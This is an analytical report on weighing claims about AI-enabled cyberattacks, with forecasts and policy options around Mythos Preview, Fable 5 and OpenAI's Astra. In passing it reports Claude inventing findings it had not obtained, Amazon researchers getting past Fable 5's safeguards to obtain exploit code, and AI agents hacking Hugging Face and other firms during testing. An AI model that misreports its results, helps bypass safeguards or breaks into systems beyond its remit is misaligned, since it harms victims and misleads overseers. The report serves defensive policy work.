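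Security researchers complained that Anthropic had named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Some researchers quoted by Ars Technica that month also doubted that attackers could get so much more out of a model than legitimate users did. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

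The missing traces are a serious gap, since nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. The percentage is also easy to misread. If a person makes five decisions and the model runs a thousand scans, the model has done over 99% of the steps, but the five decisions may include which ministry to attack and what to steal. The broader doubt looks weaker now, though, because a year later Microsoft, CrowdStrike and two governments described the same arrangement, in which people chose targets and software did most of the rest. Anthropic was probably right about the kind of attack, but its exact percentage deserves little weight.

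*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, examined over 2,800 incidents of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It linked about 80% of the incidents to attackers who used AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it described nearly every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, including Emotet, a criminal operation that had long since disappeared.

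Even with sound evidence about the groups, the method would have exaggerated AI's role. It would have classed a gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note as an "attacker who uses AI" and counted all the gang's incidents as AI-driven. A forecaster could not learn from that count what the AI did in those incidents.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware, which used an open model to write its malicious scripts as it ran. News reports treated it as a criminal tool, but it was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study and uploaded to a public malware-scanning service. ESET had said from the start that PromptLock might be a proof of concept and that it had seen no attacks using it. The code showed that the technique worked, but a sample on a scanning service, without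 a victim, isn't evidence that attackers are using it.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

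If Segal is right, the theft shows that a company's own AI tools can be a weak point, not that the thieves had a model capable of breaking in. This distinction greatly affects any total of losses from AI-enabled hacking. Counting the whole sum would add a loss ten times the FBI's confirmed figure for AI-assisted investment fraud in 2025. Leaving it out would also be wrong if the thieves needed the hijacked tool to succeed.

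### What beginners can do

In November 2026 Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, described finding a vulnerability in six hours with two free models (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). He had already ruled out abandoned software and heavily studied systems such as Linux when Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested WordPress plugins that manage files. He chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 websites use, and began by searching its code for a phrase that Gemini had given him but that he did not understand.

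The flaw he found lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator did not intend. An outside organisation confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of his report, and the flaw received a CVE number. This is convincing evidence that a beginner can now find some real flaws in widely used software at almost no cost.

Otto's result is much weaker evidence that beginners can carry out attacks. He did not attack anyone, and an attacker would still have to find sites that use the plugin, lure their administrators and profit from the result. Otto also covers security for a living, so he knew what to report and to whom. CyberScoop would also have been less likely to publish an article about a reporter who found nothing in six hours. A proper test would give two similar groups of beginners the same targets, provide a model to only one group, and count failures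 as well as successes.

The autumn attacks do not fill this gap. The best-documented users of AI in them are state-linked groups that were already capable, and AI has mainly saved these groups time. The NCSC said that a typical attacker could already get everything the frameworks' tools offer.

### Were the warnings exaggerated, or was the harm delayed?

By late July 2026 Garrity had concluded that the evidence did not support the warnings. The number of exploited flaws had risen by only 10% from the previous half-year, and he called AI's impact "real but modest". But half of his data predated the Mythos Preview announcement, and he said that evidence of exploitation often arrives late. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI would transform hacking within months, not years. The NCSC dates the rise in Britain to September, and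 by the end of November it was clear that the quiet summer had not proved the warnings exaggerated.

Restricted access and early repair may instead have held back the harm. Restricted access cannot have prevented the kind of attack that spread in the autumn, since cheap open models were good enough for it, but it may have prevented a different kind. Mythos Preview was far better than any public model of the time at writing browser exploits, and Google saw no flood of new zero-days between January and August. Attackers without such a model could hardly have produced that flood, so its absence is weak evidence that they would not have used the capability if they had it.

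Early repair probably helped browser users, because browsers usually update themselves and most users soon have the fixes when Mozilla and Google repair hundreds of flaws. It probably did not help with website software and devices at the edge of company networks, where attackers concentrated. These often stay unpatched until somebody installs the update, and attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw. The 629 repairs from Anthropic's open-source reports are too few to explain much of what happened across the internet.

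The delay explanation therefore accounts for the missing zero-days better than for the rest of the record. Attackers adopted AI quickly, as warned, but the attacks that followed mostly used old weaknesses and stolen access rather than the zero-days Anthropic had emphasised in April.

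## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Nobody can yet tell whether the attacks of autumn 2026 were the worst this generation of models will cause or an early part of something larger. A forecaster can still give useful probabilities by starting from how earlier claims turned out, adjusting for new evidence, and predicting a specific number by a specific date.

### Starting probabilities from eleven milestones

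The table scores the milestones from 1995 to 2025. The second column covers only what the makers demonstrated under their own conditions, not what others expected to follow.

| Milestone | Did the claim hold? | Time to wide use by defenders | Time to known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN, 1995 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| SAGE, 2007 | Yes | Under a year inside Microsoft, 9 years before outsiders could buy it | No sign of it |
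| Exploits from patches, 2008 | Yes | No sign of it | No clear case, but common by hand |
| AEG and Mayhem, 2011–12 | Yes | About 8 years | No clear case |
| AFL, 2013, and OSS-Fuzz, 2016 | Yes | 3 years from AFL, months from OSS-Fuzz | Already using simpler fuzzers |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Yes | 4 years, Mayhem only | No clear case |
| Fifteen known flaws, April 2024 | Partly, since most of the exploits were online | No sign of it | No clear case |
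| Naptime, June 2024 | Yes | Months, inside Google | No clear case |
| o3 on Linux, May 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| XBOW, summer 2025 | Partly, since it found real flaws but may not have matched people | Some customers | No clear case |
| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Yes | 7 months, mainly the finalists | No clear case |

Nine claims held and two held in part. With so few cases, the raw share is too extreme to use as a probability. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

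(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The success rate is 77% if the two partial cases count as failures and 92% if they count as successes. Both figures may be too high, because people forget tools whose claims failed. For example, the table omits the neural-network fuzzers whose results outsiders disputed, and adding them as one failure lowers the 77% to 71%. A starting probability of 70 to 90% therefore seems reasonable for a lab's claim about what its model did in a test the lab describes.

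The estimate for adoption by defenders should be much lower. Of the eight milestones that are at least two years old, only OSS-Fuzz spread widely beyond its maker within two years of launch, so the formula gives 2/10, or 20%.

The formula would give 10% for attackers, but that figure is useless because most attackers' tools leave no public record. Language-model agents as a group are a better guide. Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by Claude about 19 months after the GPT-4 result of April 2024, and attackers were using such agents widely about two and a half years after that result.

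The next delay may be shorter. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best hacking model that anyone could download and run in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. The gap had previously been 6 to 10 months. For a new capability that attackers would find useful, a forecaster might start with a 50% chance that somebody documents its use in attacks within a year. This figure is a judgement based on the recent cases, not a result from the table.

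### Updating on new evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The calculation uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a lab suggests that its new model finds at least twice as many serious flaws per dollar as the best public model. This goes well beyond a single demonstration, and people have often been wrong when they extended a result to new conditions, so the example starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Three pieces of evidence then arrive:

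- Maintainers confirm one old flaw that the lab has described in full.
- Outsiders run both models on the same code with equal budgets and no flaws marked, and the public model finds fewer than half as many serious flaws.
- A government institute finds the new model clearly ahead at exploiting flaws.

Every percentage in the first two columns is a judgement:

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
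|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectable flaw | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 35% |
| Blind replication | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 65% |
| Outside test | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 79% |

The inspectable flaw adds little evidence because the lab may have picked it from a very large number of runs. The outside test adds a moderate amount because it measures exploiting flaws, while the claim is about finding them. The replication is the most informative because it compares the two models on the ability the lab claims.

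If the public model had kept up instead, the ratio would have been 30% / 80%, or about 0.4, and the final probability 28%. Nobody has run such a replication for Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who accepts the other numbers should leave that row out, which gives 51%.

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. In November, VulnCheck, Cornelißen and several news sites all wrote about the same 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard. If the dashboard has a ratio of 2, a forecaster who starts at 25% and counts it once moves to 40%. A forecaster who reads five articles based on the dashboard and counts each one separately multiplies the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and reaches 91%. An article warrants its own ratio only for evidence independent of the dashboard, such as the curl figures VulnCheck used.

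Double counting is harder to notice when one source combines others. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability includes AISI's puzzles and simulated networks, so a forecaster who has already updated on AISI's results should give the index less weight.

### From 10,000 findings to a handful of attacks

"Impact" is too vague to forecast, because the same programme can affect repairs greatly and attacks very little. Suppose a lab announces 10,000 candidate findings in open-source software on 1 January 2027 and handles them much as Anthropic has. How many will be confirmed, repaired and exploited by the end of the year?

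| By 31 December 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by outside reviewers | 1,600 | 3,900 | 9,000 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 170 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Exploited by attackers | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The low figure for confirmed flaws is based on the 15.8% of findings that outside firms had confirmed on Anthropic's dashboard by November. But that share depends on how many reviewers a lab hires. Anthropic's firms reviewed about 830 findings a month between May and November, and at that pace they could review nearly all 10,000 in a year. The high figure is the result if they review everything and 90% of the findings are real. The middle figure is the result if they review half, consisting of the 1,680 most promising findings and 3,320 others. It uses a 94% confirmation rate for the most promising findings, the same as Anthropic's, and a guess of 70% for the rest.

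The low estimate for repairs again uses Anthropic's share of all findings, 1.7%. The high estimate assumes that the recent pace of about 100 repairs a month continues for a year. The middle estimate assumes that the lab reports half of the 3,900 confirmed flaws early enough and that maintainers repair 30% of those. The 30% lies between two measured limits. Maintainers had repaired 12.4% of all reported flaws by November, and they can have repaired at most 39% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May.

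The estimate for exploited flaws multiplies the number of repaired flaws by each of three rates, since repaired flaws are mostly the ones that become public. The low rate is 0.45%, based on two exploited flaws out of the 442 credited to Anthropic. The middle rate is the 0.65% estimated earlier for ordinary flaws of similar age, and the high rate is the 1.3% that Garrity found for AI-discovered flaws in general. VulnCheck (2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. Applying that rate as a check would give six exploited flaws.

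Luck matters a lot with numbers this small. If the true average is four, the count will usually be between one and eight. If the true average is at the low end of the estimate, there is a nearly even chance of no exploited flaws.

These rates are least likely to transfer in two situations. The first is when companies search their own code. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, more than three times the dashboard's total of unverified ones. The partners don't need to persuade volunteers to make repairs, so a forecast for their software should include far more repairs than the table does.

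The other case is when the findings are concentrated in software that attackers favour, such as programs for managing websites. The first flaw found by Anthropic that Garrity saw attackers use was in one of these programs, Ghost. Kovacs (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*, that Drupal, another such program, had confirmed attacks on a critical flaw found by Anthropic's scanner. This came after VulnCheck's count of two exploited flaws. For 10,000 findings in website software, the high column is a better starting point than the middle one.

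### Three questions that somebody can settle

A forecast is hard to score unless the question specifies a date, a source and a rule for doubtful cases. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a good example. It lists the 19 countries that count, who may attribute the attack, and what counts as disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the answer on 1 July 2026 was no.

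Even so, a yes to the question would not have shown that a model could exploit software, because an attack would have counted even if AI had only written the deceptive emails. The 4% is also weak evidence of foresight, because it was the crowd's last estimate before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack.

The following questions are narrower, and the probabilities are judgements.

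1. *How many findings will Anthropic's dashboard list as "patched upstream" in its last update before 1 June 2027?* At about 100 a month, the 629 of November would grow to around 1,300. A range of 900 to 2,500 allows for a slowdown or for more help from Anthropic's scanning service. Anthropic counts a repair only if it landed after the report was sent. If the company changes that definition, the last update under the old one should decide the question.
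2. *On 30 June 2027, will VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws contain at least ten CVEs credited to Anthropic?* Garrity's public list of credited CVEs supplies the names. It grew from 126 in July to 442 in November, and would reach about 1,150 at that pace. Exploitation rates of 0.65% and 1.3% then give about 7 and 15 exploited flaws. The chance of ten or more is 22% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one. If the lower rate is three times as likely to be right, the overall chance is 40%. A forecast of 35% allows for the newest flaws, which attackers will have had little time to use.
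3. *By 31 December 2027, will AISI report that a model anyone can download has completed Zero Energy at least once?* If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, such a model should exist by the summer. A forecast of 65% leaves room for a longer gap and for the possibility that AISI never publishes the test.

### How published forecasts have fared

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve at hacking. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most with some experience in AI, answered a survey by the AI Digest. One question was about Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. The best score at the time was 35%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 62% and the actual score was 82%. The same people were almost exactly right about two benchmarks in machine learning and mathematics.

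Based on the respondents' written reasons, Epoch AI blames two mistakes. Some respondents called the puzzles hard without extending the existing trend, and others expected labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The respondents did better on a broader question, giving a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cyber risk from low to medium, which it did.

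*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, extended the trend by fitting a curve to past results. It predicted Cybench scores of 80% by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. The first prediction was very close, although Dean allowed ten attempts per puzzle and capped the cost at what a person would charge, so the predicted and actual scores are not strictly comparable. The second came true early, since Mythos Preview had essentially reached 100% by April 2026.

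Dean's later predictions are much less certain. They use a "hacking horizon", the time a team of five experts would need for a task that a model completes in half its attempts. Dean expected it to reach 5 hours in December 2026, 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December 2027. The last step, a 500-fold increase in four months, follows from the scenario's assumption that AI will by then be speeding up AI research enormously, not from any measured trend in hacking.

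Measured trends are steep enough without that assumption. AISI estimates the length of task, in expert time, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. If the length doubles every d months, it grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

A doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9. Three months of new data therefore doubled the growth a forecaster would have projected for the next year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

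Two other groups have similar results. Using data from the research organisation METR, AISI calculates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models against ten professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

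The agreement makes rapid growth very likely, but it does not establish a particular doubling time. The newest models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead they are. The tasks also don't include defenders. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

Forecasts of the number of flaws have also been too low. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026)). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. At the average pace since July, the year's total would be about 123,000, just above the interval.

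The miss was much harder to see in spring. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) reported that CVEs from January to April were 46% above FIRST's forecast, but it used an annual figure of 43,757 instead of the published median of 59,427. Spread evenly over the year, that median implies about 19,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual number was only about 2% higher. Gamblin also traced almost all of the excess to two organisations, which shows that such counts can rise without any general change in software.

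Cybercrime losses are the closest measure of public harm, and forecasters expect AI to affect them too. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

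If losses kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 rate, about 27% a year, they would reach $87 billion in 2031. The median expert forecasts less than that even if AI advances rapidly, and so expects growth to slow. That seems optimistic. Many respondents thought deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, would drive the losses, so high losses in 2026 would be weak evidence that models had made it easier to exploit software.

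### Errors in both directions

Some forecasters overestimate the harm implied by an announcement because they count every flaw found as an attack. In the middle column of the 10,000-finding forecast, attackers exploit four flaws, so counting all 10,000 as attacks overestimates by a factor of 2,500.

Ignoring the cost of failed searches can cause an error almost as large. Anthropic's successful OpenBSD run cost $50, so a forecaster who counts only that run would expect a $1 million budget to produce 20,000 comparable discoveries. Counting all the runs, which cost $20,000, lowers the forecast to 50 discoveries, and even that assumes searches of other software would find them at the same rate.

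Testing a model with a weak harness or a small budget leads to the opposite mistake of underestimating it. Lyptus Research found that a leading model handled tasks of about 3 hours with its standard token budget and 10.5 hours with a larger one. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. A forecaster who relies on the smaller-budget result could think a capability is most of a year away when a well-funded attacker already has it.

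Negative results also go out of date quickly. RAND, an American research institute, once gave people AI tools for hacking tasks and found no statistically significant benefit. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) mention that result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, but conclude that the agents of April 2026 put such tasks within reach of many more people, including those without special expertise. The new study compares agents with people, so it doesn't directly measure how much agents help a beginner. Still, the older finding was about tools that few attackers would have chosen by mid-2026.

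People also treat the lack of a disaster as stronger evidence against a dangerous capability than it is. Suppose such a capability would have a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster within three months, and the chance without it would be 1%. Three months without a disaster then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. A forecaster who began with a 50% probability that the capability exists should lower it only to about 48%.

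The quiet summer of 2026 was therefore very weak evidence that agents could not exploit unknown flaws in real systems. In November, CISA listed a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images. AI agents had used the flaw to take control of a machine (The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026)). One case is little evidence of how common such attacks will be, but it shows that they happen.

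## Deciding what an announcement justifies in policy

A forecaster who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true expects it to be false. An official who agrees with that 10% may still be right to act on the claim, because the official has to compare the cost of acting with the loss that acting might prevent. The usual rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the claim is true, L is the loss that the action would prevent if it is true, and C is the cost of the action.

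Suppose a lab announces that its new model can break into software that most banks use. Delaying the model's release would cost $100 million and, if the claim is true, prevent $2 billion in losses (all figures in this example are invented). An official should then favour a delay if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being true. At 10%, the expected saving is $200 million, twice the cost.

L includes only the losses that the action would prevent, so it is easy to overstate. If attackers can already do the same damage with another model, delaying this one prevents almost no loss. A cheaper action may also prevent most of the loss. Suppose the banks could prevent $1.5 billion of the $2 billion loss by spending $20 million to update their software faster. Delaying the release as well would prevent only another $500 million. At 10%, that is worth $50 million, half of what the delay costs.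 So the delay is worthwhile by itself but not in addition to the updates.

### When to wait for a test

Suppose an independent test could report in four weeks. It would support the claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. With a starting probability of 10%, the chance of a supportive result is 18%, and half of those results would be correct. The official would delay the release only after a supportive result, but some of the harm might happen during the four weeks:

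| Choice | Expected saving | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Wait, and lose 10% of the possible saving | $162 million | $18 million | $144 million |
| Wait, and lose 50% of the possible saving | $90 million | $18 million | $72 million |

Waiting is better here if it loses less than about a third of the possible saving, ignoring the cost of the test. A wait short enough to meet that condition is realistic, since AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in the month of the announcement. The official can also take cheap precautions immediately and postpone only the expensive decision until after the test.

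### Matching the action to the evidence

| Evidence | What it usually justifies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | Asking the lab for data by a deadline | The request costs little, and the answer affects every later decision |
| A result that outsiders can inspect | Independent testing, with older models on the same tasks | One real flaw may be the best of thousands of runs |
| A replicated result | Money for repairs and faster updating | Other people can now do it too |
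| Use by attackers | Emergency measures with an end date, such as disconnecting exposed systems | Waiting now costs the most |

Replication with other models strengthens the case for repairs but weakens the case for restricting the original model. The table is only a starting point, because a large enough avoidable loss can justify acting sooner.

Faster updates, stronger logins and help for overloaded maintainers are worthwhile whether or not a particular announcement is accurate, because they also protect against ordinary criminals. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) offered defenders a first set of recommendations three days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source software will pay for repairing flaws in widely used projects, automating those repairs, and making projects resistant to whole classes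 of attack. This work would be useful even if Mythos Preview were no better than its rivals.

Restricting one company's model helps only while that model can do something that others can't. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A restriction based on a lab's lead should therefore have an expiry date, or at least a date for checking whether the lead still exists.

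### The bank chiefs' meeting in April

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the possible risks and take precautions. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, so the warning took little effort, and even a small chance that Anthropic was right would have justified it. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting that Friday.

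*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticizes the meeting for producing no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers later break into one of the banks, a court may have to work out what its chief executive learned that day. The article proposes that regulators define in advance what justifies such a meeting and who must attend. After each meeting, they would send a confidential summary to the attendees, who would have to pass it to their boards' risk committees.

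A written summary would let officials compare the warning with later evidence. Regulators might object that lawyers could obtain the summary and that it would limit the regulators' freedom in later cases. But without one, the banks' lawyers will still interpret the warning, relying only on their clients' memories.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government took a much more disruptive step on 12 June, when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public three days earlier, with safeguards that block many hacking requests. It gave selected partners the other, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

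The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

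If Anthropic is right, L was close to zero for the reported behaviour, because attackers could have used any of those models instead. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand summary, officials had asked the National Security Agency to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". But proof that the bypass worked would not show that it gave attackers anything new. The officials may have feared that the method would also unlock more dangerous abilities, which would have been a better reason to act.

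Waiting a few days would probably have done little harm. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that it had already confirmed that other models could do the same. Officials could have asked an independent tester to repeat that comparison. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

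The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and continued to do so after the suspension ended. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too.

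### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI acted before it had proof, but took smaller steps. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level without human help:

- It finds zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems and builds working exploits for them.
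- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and continued testing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the definition. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also chained flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

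The "Critical" rating did not stop the release, which came two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had decided that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough, though it expected them to hinder defenders more than it wanted. At first, it also reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers. An official who read "Critical" as "too dangerous to release" would therefore have misunderstood the rating.

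The pause is a good example of the action threshold because it was limited and easy to reverse, and the answer came within a month. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the main tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. AISI published its support for the rating three months after the release.

### The European Commission's power to test

The European Commission can now demand the access needed to test a model independently. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU had asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. A company that refuses an information request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

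*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can test AI models. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also demand the same access as the company's own employees, and can have the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. It may appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months.

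In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act. A dangerous ability is not enough if the company has met its obligations. This rule makes it harder to ban a model because of an alarming headline, but it could also slow the response to a new danger that the law doesn't cover.

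Legal powers are of little use without people to run the tests. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which enforces these rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

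The first formal cases may concern accidents during testing rather than claims about capability. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that investigations could open that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such accidents.

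### Who should get a restricted model

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model, and the company can widen access later if the danger proves smaller than expected. But at the recent pace of about 100 fixes a month, a six-month restriction would give open-source maintainers time to fix only about 600 of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries. But the company also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The first partners therefore got a long head start over most other defenders. In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

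| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

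Two days is a short delay for a maintainer who needs to check a flaw. Delays are more serious for testing firms. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that decisions also depend on the applicant's legal environment and on whether somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they may exclude defenders in countries that attackers also target.

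A company that restricts a model also gains influence over its customers and competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms need separate approval for each service or product they build on the restricted models, while Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security. This is a good reason to let somebody else review refusals, though it does not show that Anthropic restricted the model to gain an advantage. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work.

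Officials also shouldn't count on a voluntary restriction to last. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after it said on 2 June that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities.

### What GPT-2 can and cannot teach

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it for disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement with this episode and argues that both had elements of a publicity stunt, but says Anthropic's caution may be justified.

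The GPT-2 precedent shows that a company can attract attention by calling its product dangerous, and that people may later find the withheld model quite ordinary. It is a much weaker guide to whether withholding a hacking model is worthwhile. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox while few people had Mythos Preview, but delaying GPT-2 gave the public no similar flaws to fix. Outsiders can also test an exploit by running it, while it is far harder to measure how much a plausible paragraph misleads people.

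The releases also differed in whether the company could withdraw the model. OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, so it could not take the model back. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, and the June suspension showed that it can withdraw one within hours. That makes a cautious general release less risky than publishing the weights, although withdrawing a model cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

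### A one-page reporting standard

Officials could make these decisions more easily if every lab reported the same basic facts. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a shared scale for a narrower problem, ways around a model's safeguards. Their proposal scores each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A standard for hacking announcements could fit in one table:

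| Item | What the lab should report | What was missing for Mythos Preview in April |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its tools, any human help and any defences switched off | Records showing how much help people gave |
| Runs and cost | All runs, including failures, and total spending for each project | Totals for most projects |
| Baselines | Results for an older model and a conventional tool with equal budgets | A fuzzer tested on equal terms |
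| Outside review | Who checked the findings, who selected them, and how many the reviewers rejected | A random sample, and the number rejected |
| Withheld share | The number and percentage withheld, with reasons | An exact total |
| Later disclosure | A calendar date for each group of withheld findings | The dates when the 135-day periods began |

Officials could ask for the page within two weeks of an announcement and for an updated version 90 days later. If a lab leaves an item blank without a good reason, officials should treat any conclusion that depends on that item as unsupported.
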